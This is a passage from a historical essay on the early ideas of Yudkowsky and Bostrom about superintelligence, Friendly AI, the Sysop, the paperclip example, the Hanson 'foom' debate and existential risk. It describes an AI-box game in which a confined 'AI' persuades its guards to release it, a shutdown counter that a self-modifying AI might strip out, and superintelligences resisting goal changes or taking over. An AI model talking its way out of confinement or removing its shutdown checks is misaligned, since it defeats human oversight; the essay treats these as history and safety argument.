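In *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), Yudkowsky set a deadline of 2010, and preferably 2005, for finishing a seed AI. He thought nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out humanity, and that a superintelligence was the best protection against it. Drexler had wanted the right people to develop nanotechnology first, but Yudkowsky wanted AI to get there before anyone. Under his plan, programmers would develop the AI in the open and use it at first to find bugs, and the profits would support an industry. The final version would run on rented supercomputers, ideally with "no interference from politicians".

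He opposed even a ban on nanotechnology, although he expected the technology to cause a short global war. In *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) he argued that a ban would leave the work to terrorists and rogue states, and that politicians who regulated one such technology would soon regulate AI. He also traced his dislike of suppression to the movement he came from, which he called "transhumanist anarchocapitalism". He objected to delay, too, because about 150,000 people died every day and all four of his grandparents were still alive.

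None of this explains why he thought a superintelligence would be safe. For that he relied on an argument about morality, which he set out in *Singularity Analysis*:

1. Moral questions have true answers. In his words, "questions of morality are questions of truth".
2. A superintelligence would be better than people at finding out what is true.
3. A goal that somebody merely programs into an AI has no justification behind it, so it will tend to disappear as the AI rewrites itself. A goal with good reasons behind it will last.
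4. A superintelligence will therefore end up pursuing the right goals, whatever its programmers put in.

Yudkowsky gave an 85% chance that beyond some point an AI would certainly end up with the rational goals. He mocked people who expected to still enjoy chocolate after the Singularity by calling them "futurian chocolateers". He listed the possibility that an AI might retain arbitrary goals set by its programmers, but he rated it "very slightly plausible" and warned that nobody must try it.

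He had also considered that there might be no right goals. In that case, he thought, nothing mattered, including human extinction, so the possibility could be ignored. Suppose the probability that anything matters is *p*, and that if something does, hurrying is worth 10 and waiting is worth 6. Hurrying has an expected value of 10*p* and waiting 6*p*, so hurrying is better for any *p* above zero.

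But this leaves out a third case, in which people care about their lives and friends even though no fact about the universe would make a machine care about them too. Extinction would then be a loss to those people, and the machine would have no reason to avoid causing it.

Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might not survive the Singularity. In September 1998 he told the list that he was still sure "the Powers will be ethical" (meaning the superintelligences), but no longer sure that this ruled out "taking us apart for spare atoms". He said his commitment to the Singularity would be much the same whether the chance of such outcomes was 0% or 90%, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". Someone who holds the total view could answer that it would not, if the successors had good enough lives, though Yudkowsky was thinking more of their wisdom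 than their happiness. On a person-affecting view, humanity's death would be about the worst thing that could happen.

### SL4 and the Singularity Institute

In February 2000 Yudkowsky started a mailing list called SL4, short for Shock Level 4. The name came from his ranking of people by how much of the future they could contemplate calmly. Ordinary people were at level 0, readers of *Wired* at level 1, science-fiction fans at level 2, and Extropians, who were comfortable with nanotechnology and uploading, at level 3. Level 4 was for the Singularity and the end of life as anyone knew it, and the list was for people who could discuss that without shock. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by a subscriber to both SL4 and the Extropians' list, describes SL4 as splitting off from the Extropians. The subscriber remembers that a main topic was whether AI would be safe by default,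 and that Yudkowsky argued it would be dangerous.

That July Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the early money. Its original purpose was to build a seed AI. He now thought a small private team might be enough, and he dropped the plans for open development and a new industry.

By September Yudkowsky was defending a different view of what AIs would want, in an Extropians list thread titled "Why would AI want to be friendly?" The subscriber Zero Powers thought that a superintelligence would resent spending its time on people's puny problems. Yudkowsky replied that Zero Powers would feel this way because evolution had given him goals centred on himself, but an AI would have no such feelings unless someone put them there. Zero Powers also thought a superintelligence would be too curious to sit around granting wishes.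 Yudkowsky saw no conflict, and in another message that day he suggested that it would seek knowledge to grant wishes better.

When someone else asked why an AI would bother to exterminate people, Yudkowsky agreed that it would have no motive to. The danger, he wrote, was that it would see "no particular difference between humans and other pieces of matter" and use them as spare parts.

But he hadn't given up the older view. If there was an objective morality, he told Zero Powers, the goals that programmers started with "will get junked anyway". Friendliness was for the case where no objective morality existed. After several weeks he complained that nobody was bothering to distinguish an AI's final goals from the means to them. Samantha Atkins replied, as his answer to her shows, that anyone leading "the greatest project in human history" had better learn to motivate people.

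### The step that changed

His change of mind depends on the distinction he wanted the list to grasp, between intelligence and goals. Intelligence helps a mind find ways to achieve its goals but doesn't supply them, so an extremely intelligent mind can want practically anything. Bostrom later named this the orthogonality thesis, because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like directions at right angles.

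It undermines the third step of the 1998 argument. A superintelligence might know everything about human morality, including why people find it compelling, and use that knowledge only to predict their behavior. It is also not obvious that programmed goals would fade as the machine rewrote itself. A mind that wants people to flourish will judge changes to its code by whether they help people flourish, so it has a reason to reject changes that would make it stop caring. But a mind that wants something worthless has the same reason to protect that goal. The designers therefore have to build benevolence in, and they may not get a second try.

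Someone who believes in objective morality can still object that a fully rational mind would know moral truths and be motivated by them. Philosophers haven't settled whether this is true, which is enough reason for anyone about to build a superintelligence not to count on it.

### Creating Friendly AI

In June 2001 Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length design for a benevolent machine. He used "Friendly AI" to mean an AI that can make plans in the real world and whose actions benefit humans and do not harm them. He ruled out any method that relied on the AI staying stupid or believing something false, because neither would last. He thought a hostile superintelligence would mean total loss even if it were "locked in a basement" with only a text terminal.

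The AI also had to cope with its designers' mistakes. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a planet where politicians fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both parties want fewer accidents, but each believes its own side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, even if its programmers had backed the other. It would treat what they told it as evidence of what they were trying to achieve.

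He proposed a simple emergency brake as well. If a self-improving program normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, a counter can add up those that no programmer has reviewed:

1. At 50,000 the program stops trying to improve itself and calls the programmers.
2. At 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down.
3. At 51,050 a separate piece of code shuts it down if it has failed to do so.

The counter has to run after every improvement, because a fast machine could improve a great deal in an hour. Yudkowsky called the device makeshift. It would miss a few improvements of very high quality, and an AI able to read its own code might mistake it for a bug and remove it. He therefore wanted the AI to have its own reason to stop, the belief that it was fallible and that too much unguided change might damage its benevolence. But this makes the safeguard depend on the goals it is supposed to protect, and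 an AI whose benevolence was already faulty might see no reason to stop.

In 2002, Yudkowsky tested the idea of confinement in two private text conversations, in which he played an AI trying to talk its way out of a sealed computer. Nathan Russell, from SL4, and David McFadzean, who had run the Extropians list, played the guards. Both were sure beforehand that they would refuse to release the AI, but both let it out. Yudkowsky never published the conversations, so nobody can check how he persuaded them. Two games prove little, but they cast some doubt on the assumption that guards could simply say no.

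### The Sysop

*Creating Friendly AI* also described what a successful AI might do next, which extropians found much harder to accept. Yudkowsky thought it might become the "Sysop" of the solar system, short for system operator, the person who ran an early computer bulletin board. The Sysop would underlie all matter as an operating system underlies the programs on a computer. People could do as they liked with their own share, but if they tried to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house, they would get an "illegal operation" error.

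Yudkowsky had two reasons for thinking this necessary. First, if everyone could live under a superintelligence of their own choosing, sooner or later one of those superintelligences would be an aggressor. If each had a 1% chance of being one, the chance of having no aggressors would be 37% with 100 superintelligences and under 1% with 500. Second, perfect defences would stop aggressors, but they would also let a ruler create and torture trillions of minds without anyone being able to intervene. He called this a "hell polis", after the communities of uploaded minds in a novel by Greg Egan.

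Everyone alive would receive a six-billionth of the solar system. Without the sun, each share would contain about as much matter as an asteroid 70 kilometres across. Yudkowsky saw that people might then make so many copies of themselves that they became poor, as Hanson's uploaded lawyers do. He suggested that anyone who created a new person should have to give that person enough matter and computing power to live on.

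In March 2001 he had issued critics on the Extropians list a standing challenge to name "one concrete thing" that a person should be able to do and that a Sysop would forbid. Jim Fehlinger was uneasy about the Sysop's power, because it would have to out-think any group of its clients, however large, to be sure that they couldn't conspire against it. Someone replying to the challenge asked whether people could split off a universe of their own and leave the Sysop irrevocably behind, and whether everyone could leave together if they all agreed.

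This is central to the libertarian objection. The extropians had put up with an owner's absolute power over their mailing list because subscribers could leave and start another. To prevent a hell polis, a Sysop would have to stop people from leaving its control permanently, which would make it a state they could not escape.

The argument resumed that August. A subscriber posting as Reason saw the Sysop as a machine version of an old paradox, in which a libertarian society can survive only if somebody coerces the people who would set up a different kind. Eugene Leitl preferred "the Santa scenario, reindeer, elves, sleigh, and all". Brian Atkins replied that the Sysop would not force anyone to live in a particular way and would only protect people's choices. That is true of everyone except those who choose to coerce others. Most libertarians allow force against such people, but they disliked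 the idea of a single enforcer that nobody could replace.

Another critic doubted that the Sysop could do the job. No general method can predict what every possible program will do, so the Sysop would have to confine everyone to a finite space or accept some dangers it couldn't detect. The critic also compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who needs accurate information about what everybody wants and can't get it. This was close to Hayek's argument against planners. One defender answered that there would be a Sysop only if a Friendly AI judged it best, and that the AI could reverse that decision later. But this answer assumes the AI is already Friendly, and people who distrust concentrated power mostly worry about what happens if it isn't.

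*The Sysop and the Cassandra*, written more than twenty years later, recalls similar doubts at a talk Yudkowsky gave around 2001 at a Foresight Institute conference. Its author remembers that five people came and that they were amused and critical.

In December 2001 Yudkowsky still insisted that the Sysop Scenario was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", and that the choice would belong to the first Friendly superintelligence. Then he lost patience and wrote that people should "consider the Sysop Scenario junked" and "leave the Singularity blank".

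Yudkowsky dropped the name, but much of the problem remained, because a superintelligence meant to benefit everyone still needs a way to decide between people who disagree. In 2004 he proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the superintelligence would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and act where those wishes agreed. This answers the complaint that a few programmers would impose their own values on everyone, but leaves open how anyone could write such a program and what happens if the wishes never agree.

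### His own account of the mistake

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in blog posts in September and October 2008. He recalled that he had started working on Friendly AI as a fallback, in case there was no objective morality for a machine to discover. For some time afterwards, he kept patching his old plans without admitting that he had been wrong. He eventually realized that he might have destroyed the world if his first projects had succeeded.

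In *Beyond the Reach of God*, one of the last of these posts, Yudkowsky used Conway's Game of Life to attack the optimism that he thought had misled him. The game is a grid of cells that switch on or off by fixed rules, depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A large enough grid can carry out any computation, so in principle it could contain a thinking creature. If the rules lead to that creature being tortured, it will be tortured, because no rule prevents unfair outcomes. Yudkowsky thought that nothing in real physics prevents a species from going extinct through a single error either.

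He wrote these recollections for readers he wanted to teach to reason better, and he gave the story a moral. But the dated messages support him on the main points. The change in his views took at least three years. In September 2000 he was treating Friendliness as a fallback. When he revised *The Singularitarian Principles* in April 2001, two months before *Creating Friendly AI* came out, he kept the statement that a superintelligence would "probably" be super-ethical, though he no longer knew whether that meant it would be kind.

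### Paperclips

The best-known illustration of Yudkowsky's later view is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. *Creating Friendly AI* contains a forerunner, in which an AI that has to solve the Riemann hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment and exterminates humanity in the process. He attributed this story to an imaginary sceptic.

The example of an AI that makes paperclips appeared in 2003. That March, Yudkowsky told the Extropians list that the hostile AIs he feared would lack every human quality except intelligence, which they would devote to making endless paperclips. He added that this seems stupid to people only because they judge it by human morality. Bostrom's paper "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence", from the same year, describes a superintelligence that turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip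 factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal.

Solving the Riemann hypothesis is a reasonable goal, and the disaster in that example comes from everything the programmers forgot to mention. The paperclip example shows that a powerful mind could have a goal with no value at all. Yudkowsky's larger fear was that designers would fail to give an AI the goal they intended and would end up with one as pointless as making paperclips, though the example is easy to misread as a warning about careless factory owners.

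It isn't clear who thought of it first. When several old extropians met online in January 2026, Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg both said they might have, according to Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026). They and Bostrom had read the same mailing list for years, so it may have started as a remark that no one recorded.

### The debate with Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued on the blog Overcoming Bias about whether one AI was likely to quickly become more powerful than the rest of the world, or whether many AIs were more likely to develop together. A single dominant AI's goals would matter more than anything else about it, whereas many AIs would each have to deal with the others, and a mistake in one might be survivable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly the Singularity Institute, collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).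 "Foom" was Hanson and Yudkowsky's word for a sudden takeoff.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which asks investors for money to build tools that will improve one another. It plans to work in private and then suddenly take over much of the economy. He expected most investors to refuse, because companies usually do better by buying most of their tools from specialists, and their discoveries leak to competitors.

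He expected change to be fast. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 230,000 years among hunters, every 900 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial age. Growth became roughly 250 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. After a third jump of similar size, the economy would double every three weeks to three months. But he expected the whole world economy to speed up, as it had before. Britain industrialized first and grew rich and powerful, but it did not leave other countries behind permanently. His estimates rest on only two past transitions, and the new technology did not do its own research in either of them.

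Yudkowsky thought that was the decisive difference. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he considered the engineers at Intel, who use computers to design computers. He guessed that faster computers would only shorten the doubling time for chip power from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen, because the engineers' own thinking sets the pace. If the engineers were programs running on the chips they designed, their thinking would speed up too, and each doubling would take less time than the last, as in Solomonoff's series. An AI that improved its own algorithms would progress even faster, since it wouldn't have to wait for a factory to make new chips.

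Yudkowsky also pointed to human evolution. Chimpanzee and human brains have the same general design, and the two lineages split only a few million years ago, yet only humans built cities. He inferred that modest changes to a brain can have enormous effects. Hanson attributed more of this difference to culture, which lets people accumulate what others have learned. He expected AI to also need a huge stock of knowledge that no small team could assemble, whereas Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights about architecture to be enough.

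*Why AI may not foom* notes that Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was a nuclear chain reaction. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes 0.9994 more on average, after 10,000 rounds the reaction has shrunk to a four-hundredth of its original size. If each causes 1.0006, as in the first reactor in 1942, it has grown 400 times. A project that seems stalled might therefore need only a slight improvement to take off. The analogy fails in one respect, because the ten-thousandth uranium atom is as easy to split as the first, while Hanson had been saying since 1998 that improvements to a mind get harder to find.

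Yudkowsky later conceded that this was the central question. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he asked what return an AI would get from reinvesting its intelligence in making itself more intelligent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* puts the question in a form researchers can try to measure. Let *r* be the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort put into it doubles. When AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, progress accelerates if *r* is above one and slows if it is below one. Suppose the first doubling takes a year. With *r* = 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and in theory infinitely many would fit into three and a half years. With *r* = ½, each takes twice as long as the last, so the fourth takes eight years. Forethought thinks the evidence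 favours a value high enough for progress to accelerate, but the estimates are very uncertain. They come from years when humans did the research, and experiments also need computing power that better software can't replace.

So far Hanson has been closer to the truth about who would build advanced AI and how. Several large companies have built systems of similar ability by using vast amounts of hardware to train them on an enormous amount of human writing. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", but that phrase describes what worked fairly well. Yudkowsky did better at predicting what the systems would be like. Hanson expected progress to come from many specialized tools, but today a single model can write software, prove theorems and discuss contract law. Yudkowsky also called source code the natural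 domain of AI, and it is one of the fields in which AI has advanced fastest.

Recent progress, with METR's time horizon doubling every few months, is consistent with both men's forecasts. Both expected very rapid change once machines could do the work of researchers. They disagreed about whether one project would then pull far ahead of the others, and none had by December 2026.

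## Bostrom and the concept of existential risk, 1996 to 2005

As a philosophy student in London, Nick Bostrom read the same mailing list as Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had planned to build a superintelligence before he came to fear one, but Bostrom had no such plan. He was interested in everything that might go wrong with the technologies the extropians hoped for, and in 2002 he grouped the worst outcomes under the term "existential risks."

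Bostrom recalled in *Apology for an Old Email* that he posted to the list only occasionally and contributed to its silly and offensive material as well as its interesting ideas. In October 1997 he told subscribers about *Foundations of Transhumanism*, his website for academic transhumanists. When he could find nothing suitable on a topic, he filled the gaps with short papers of his own. He also included *Engines of Creation*, which he considered very good but not really academic.

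### The World Transhumanist Association

In February 1998, Bostrom's *Announcement* told the list about the World Transhumanist Association (WTA), which he founded with the British philosopher David Pearce. The WTA aimed to turn transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline". Bostrom later explained that the founders also wanted it to be open to transhumanists of every political view and free of the "cultishness" that critics saw in some earlier groups. That October, the two men told supporters in *WTA Update 2* that people are won over in coffee rooms.

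Pearce's main cause was abolishing suffering in humans and other animals, which he proposed to do with drugs and later perhaps genetic engineering. People would then be guided by "gradients of bliss", the differences between good feelings and better ones. Pearce, a utilitarian, valued how life feels to whoever is living it, whereas Max More had valued growth and self-improvement.

The association needed a founding statement, and Bostrom asked the Extropians list for comments on a draft. The draft, *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (1998), named two possible tragedies. "Ill-motivated technophobia" might deprive people of the benefits of technology, or intelligent life might go extinct in a disaster or war involving advanced technologies. Tom Bell replied that the text wasn't really a set of principles and might be better called a declaration. Bostrom agreed and offered a new clause advocating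 "the well-being of all sentience", which covered artificial minds, animals and possible extraterrestrials as well as humans. On 8 April he announced the first *Transhumanist Declaration*.

Max More had commented on the draft, but he didn't add extinction to his own principles when he revised them later that year. He subtitled version 3.0 "A Transhumanist Declaration" and wrote in it of values "centered on our well being". He was contrasting these values with religious authority, so he wasn't deliberately excluding animals, but he didn't include them.

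The sentience clause makes it easier to care about the distant future. If every being that can feel matters, including kinds that nobody has built yet, a natural question is how many there could be. But the clause doesn't imply the total view, because someone can care about every sentient being that exists and still deny that creating more would be good.

The Declaration's emphasis on risk grew over time. The version in *The Transhumanist Declaration* (Baily, Sandberg, Bostrom, More and others, 2009) calls for reducing existential risks as an urgent and heavily funded priority, and mentions responsibilities to future generations. By then the WTA had become much larger than the Extropy Institute. Bostrom put the WTA's membership in 2005 at about 3,000, in more than 100 countries.

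### What counts as an existential risk

In April 2001, Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto. He posted an expanded version on the institute's website, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and wondered whether it could become one of the institute's white papers. The WTA's journal published it the next year.

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, classified risks by their scope, meaning how many people they threaten, and their intensity, meaning how badly each person would suffer. His examples form a grid:

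| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |
| Local | Recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Intelligent life here includes posthumans and machines, so the end of the human species would not automatically qualify. The word "permanently" excludes a dark age that eventually ends, or a Nazi-style empire that lasts ten years. Bostrom also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity could recover.

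Bostrom treated the probability of a risk as the best estimate people could make at the time. Before the first atomic explosion, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but he counted it as the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure then. He thought people were badly prepared for such dangers because they had learned to handle fires, epidemics and wars by trial and error, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction.

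### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, with names partly inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper".

Bostrom used the term "bang" for a fairly sudden disaster that wipes out intelligent life. In his tentative ranking of bangs, the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, nuclear war second, and the possibility that people live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down third. A badly programmed superintelligence was fourth and an engineered virus fifth. Accidental grey goo ranked lower because careful engineering could prevent it, and an asteroid impact was near the bottom.

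In a crunch, people survive but can never become posthuman. For example, a religious or ecological movement might take over the world, halt technological progress, and use surveillance or mind control to stay in power forever. Civilization might also collapse and be unable to rebuild because it had already used up the easily reached coal and oil. Bostrom also listed "dysgenic" pressures, under which intelligence might decline if less intellectually accomplished people had more children, but he thought this would happen far too slowly to matter.

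A shriek is a posthuman future that contains only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. For example, the first uploaded person might go through an intelligence explosion and soon outclass everyone else. If this upload were selfish, it could stop anyone else from uploading and arrange the world to suit itself.

In a whimper, posthuman civilization flourishes for a time and then gradually loses the things people value. For example, two kinds of posthuman might start with equal resources. One reinvests everything and grows by 10% each generation. The other spends some of its income on music and friendship and grows by 8%. After 100 generations the music lovers own about 14% of all resources, and after 1,000 they own about one part in 90 million. They are still getting richer, so they could carry on if everyone respected their property. Otherwise, more efficient competitors could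 take it, and music would disappear.

Bostrom thought society might prevent this by taxing the pure reinvestors, but any society that refused would outgrow the rest. The tax might therefore require a "singleton", a single highest authority such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. The idea is close to Yudkowsky's Sysop and open to the same libertarian objection. A singleton could also be dangerous by Bostrom's own standards, since one with bad values could produce a crunch or a shriek.

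Bostrom wrote that it would be "misguided" to put the total probability of existential disaster below 25%. He formed this opinion by weighing many arguments, and gave no calculation or time frame. He also suspected that films and novels lead people to underestimate the chance of everyone suddenly dying, because it makes a less entertaining story than an invasion that human heroes repel.

### What Bostrom took from the extropians

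Much of Bostrom's catalogue came from people in or near the extropian movement. He cited Drexler, Freitas and a Foresight conference paper on arms races for the dangers of nanotechnology, and Hanson's article in *Extropy* for uploads. He listed Hanson's race to burn the cosmic commons among the whimpers and used Hanson's Great Filter as part of his evidence about humanity's overall chances. His superintelligence that turns the solar system into a calculating device closely resembles the one in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, and he cited an early version of that work. Hanson, Freitas and Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute all commented on the paper.

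Bostrom also repeatedly used *The End of the World*, a 1996 book on human extinction by the philosopher John Leslie. His worry about engineered viruses drew on recent news. Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally created a form of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse it infected.

The most distinctively transhumanist part of Bostrom's theory was his account of what humanity stood to lose. Leslie had written about extinction, and Bostrom added futures in which nobody dies early but people never become posthuman, or become posthuman in the wrong way.

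It makes sense that optimists developed this theory. Anyone who believed that molecular machines could rebuild a frozen brain had reason to believe that the machines could also take living things apart. People who thought such technologies were fantasies had no reason to fear them or place hope in them. The optimists also expected a very long and very good future, so they had more to lose than people who expected the world to continue much as it was.

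### An "okay outcome"

Bostrom proposed a practical rule he called Maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. Suppose one policy gives a 90% chance of a good future, and another gives an 80% chance of a future 1.5 times as good. Someone following Maxipok would choose the first, even though the second has a higher expected value (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, compared with 0.9). Bostrom presented Maxipok as a rule of thumb for setting priorities and accepted that there are other moral aims.

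He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some risk of extinction always remains, so the worst case is always that everyone is about to die. Under maximin, people should therefore "start partying as if there were no tomorrow".

Bostrom doubted that a ban could permanently stop a technology with large commercial potential, so he proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered plagues, and defences against nanotechnological weapons before the weapons themselves. He also wanted superintelligence early, because people would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other dangers, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

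Bostrom departed most strikingly from extropian politics in his willingness to justify force to regulate technology. Max More had wanted to abolish the Food and Drug Administration. Bostrom thought that if a country refused to regulate assemblers when dangerous replicators were easy to build and no defence existed, other states should first try persuasion and then, if necessary, attack preemptively.

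### The cost of delay

The following year Bostrom asked how much humanity loses by settling space later than it could. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own:

1. It contains about 10¹³ stars.
2. With advanced nanotechnology, the energy of each star might power computers that perform 10⁴² operations a second.
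3. Simulating a human mind takes perhaps 10¹⁷ operations a second, so there would be room for 10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.
4. If each lives for a century, every century of delay loses 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ a second by Bostrom's rounding.
5. Even with no simulated minds, and only ten billion biological people around each star, the loss is more than ten trillion lives a second.

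Bostrom argued that this is a reason to prioritize safety, although on the total view it seems to be an overwhelming argument for hurrying. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion equally valuable years. If humanity hurries and has a 99% chance of surviving, it can expect 990 million of those years. If it waits 10 million years and thereby makes survival certain, it also gets 990 million. One percentage point in the chance of survival is therefore worth a delay of 10 million years.

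If the odds of survival are worse, a percentage point is worth even more. Raising them from 50% to 51% would justify waiting nearly 20 million years. A ten-year delay, which is closer to what people can actually choose, would be worthwhile if it improved the odds by more than about one in 100 million. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians who hold the total view should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority.

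The size of the population doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies both sides. The argument depends on any realistic delay being tiny compared with the whole future. It doesn't show that going slower is always safer, because delay could reduce the chance of survival if other dangers accumulate in the meantime. Bostrom's title has also misled people. *Astronomical waste*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that later writers often use the phrase for the loss of the whole future, whereas he meant the value lost by reaching it late.

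### Why people alive now might prefer speed

A person-affecting view does not count the trillions of people who might be born later. If nobody alive in 2003 could live long enough to benefit from settling space, the loss from extinction would be about 40 years of life for each of the six billion people then living. Bostrom thought this would put extinction in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not automatically come first.

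He then argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance that some people alive at the time would survive that long below about 1%. Ageing might be curable within decades, and a person who lived to see the cure might then live for billions of subjective years. Even a 1% chance of so large a benefit could outweigh everything else in an ordinary life. But someone who dies of old age just before the cure misses that benefit, just as someone who dies in a catastrophe does. People who hold this view therefore have to balance the two dangers, as the islanders did with their untested drug.

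Much later, Bostrom (2026) worked out this side of the argument in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which compared developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. He assumed that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, leaving them about 1,400 years on average. If the only alternative is never launching, launching now gives people longer lives on average whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, where *x* is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

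People could also wait while researchers make the machine safer. Suppose launching now carries a 20% risk of killing everyone and waiting would halve that risk. In Bostrom's model, a life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a 2.5% yearly risk of death. Launching now gives each person an average of 1,120 years of life. Waiting two years is better, at about 1,200, but waiting ten gives only about 990 because too many people die in the meantime. On the total view, even the ten-year wait would clearly be worthwhile.

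In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another problem is that the simple model counts killing 97 of every 100 people as an improvement if it gives the other three 1,400 years each, because the total is then 4,200 years of life instead of 4,000. Bostrom answered critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by saying that he didn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, and was examining it as one possible part of a more complicated ethics. He had planned to analyse the total view too, but left it for later work that, he wrote in a note introducing the paper, "might never get done".

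### Very small probabilities

The huge populations do matter in comparing extinction prevention with other good causes. If ten billion people lived around each star of the supercluster for a billion years, there would be 10³⁰ lives of a century each. A project that raised the chance of that future by one in a billion billion would add a trillion lives on average, which is several times the number of people who have ever lived and more than any ordinary charity could save.

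Häggström warned about this kind of reasoning in his book *Here Be Dragons*, years before he criticized the 2026 paper. He imagined a lunatic in Germany with a one-in-a-million chance of building a doomsday weapon. An American president who followed this reasoning might decide to destroy all of Germany with nuclear weapons. Häggström was "extremely uneasy" that politicians might treat this kind of argument from Bostrom as a literal guide to policy.

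One response is to ignore any probability below some limit, such as one in a million. But under that rule, a factory could expose a town to a one-in-two-million chance of disaster every day. Each day's risk would be ignored, although the total over ten years would be about one in 550.

Bostrom could reply that existential risk as a whole isn't tiny, since he put it at 25% or more. The philosopher Toby Ord later estimated it at one in six for the next hundred years. This answers anyone who dismisses the danger as far-fetched, but one donor or one project may still make only a tiny difference. Bostrom wrote a dialogue about the problem in 2009 but didn't offer a solution. In it, an unarmed mugger gets a philosopher's wallet by promising him an astronomically large reward.

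Longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is among the most important things people can do, have mostly tried not to rely on such extreme cases. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue that society could reduce the risks from pandemics, asteroids and AI by enough that the work would still count under a reasonable rule for ignoring tiny probabilities. This is plausible for large programmes but much harder to establish for a single small grant.

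### Rejecting the total view

Other critics reject the claim that adding happy people makes the world better. Bostrom's argument would work even for someone who values friendship, character or beauty as well as pleasure, or who discounts the future slightly, as long as a significant part of what they value keeps adding up as more people enjoy it. But it still requires them to see some value in creating extra people.

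Bostrom himself doesn't seem to have held a simple total view. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom (2005) imagined painlessly killing all six billion people and immediately replacing them with six billion similar people. Total well-being would stay about the same, yet he thought the exchange plainly wrong because "human beings are not disposable". He therefore wanted as many living people as possible to have the chance to become posthuman, and soon.

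Later longtermists have looked for reasons that don't depend on the total view. Ord also appeals to what people owe to earlier generations, who built a civilization and handed it on. Greaves and MacAskill point out that some disasters, such as a permanent tyranny, would leave the future full of people but make their lives worse. Their argument gives many critics of the total view a reason to care about the distant future, but it is a stronger reason to prevent bad futures than to prevent an empty one.

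### When staying human counts as a disaster

Suppose ten billion people live well on Earth for a billion years, without war or disease, but never enhance themselves or settle space. Bostrom's 2002 classification counts this future as a "crunch", a type of existential disaster, although many people would consider its 10¹⁷ good lives a triumph.

The definition also makes one of Bostrom's conclusions less impressive than it seems. He wrote that without technology humanity would have no chance of avoiding existential disaster, which is true because he had already counted the failure to develop technology as such a disaster.

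He gave his best answer in *Transhumanist Values*, where he borrowed the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is valuable for you if you would want to want it after getting to know it perfectly and thinking as clearly as possible. Chimpanzees can't appreciate philosophy, and people may be equally unable to appreciate some posthuman ways of living. Those ways of living could still be valuable for people by their own standards. In the WTA's *Transhumanist FAQ*, Bostrom wrote that what is valuable about people is their ideals and experiences, not the details of their biology.

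This shows only that people might be wrong to turn down a posthuman life. Someone who understood it perfectly might still prefer to stay human. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom relied less on the word "posthuman" and wrote of "technological maturity", a state in which people have nearly all the productive power and control over nature that is possible. He also argued that, because nobody knows for certain what is valuable, humanity should preserve its ability to find out and change course. This is a better reason to fear a permanent ban on enhancement than the claim that posthuman life must be superior. People who like being human can also accept it more easily, since a society that chose to stay human could later reverse that choice.

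### The Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom moved from Yale to Oxford on a postdoctoral award from the British Academy. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute there, with money from James Martin, who had made a fortune writing and advising on information technology. The institute, which closed in 2024, belonged to the university's philosophy faculty and to a new interdisciplinary school Martin had funded. It could pay researchers to work full time on questions Bostrom had first discussed on a mailing list. The Extropy Institute closed in spring 2006.

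## How people and ideas passed into AI-risk institutions, 2000 to 2022

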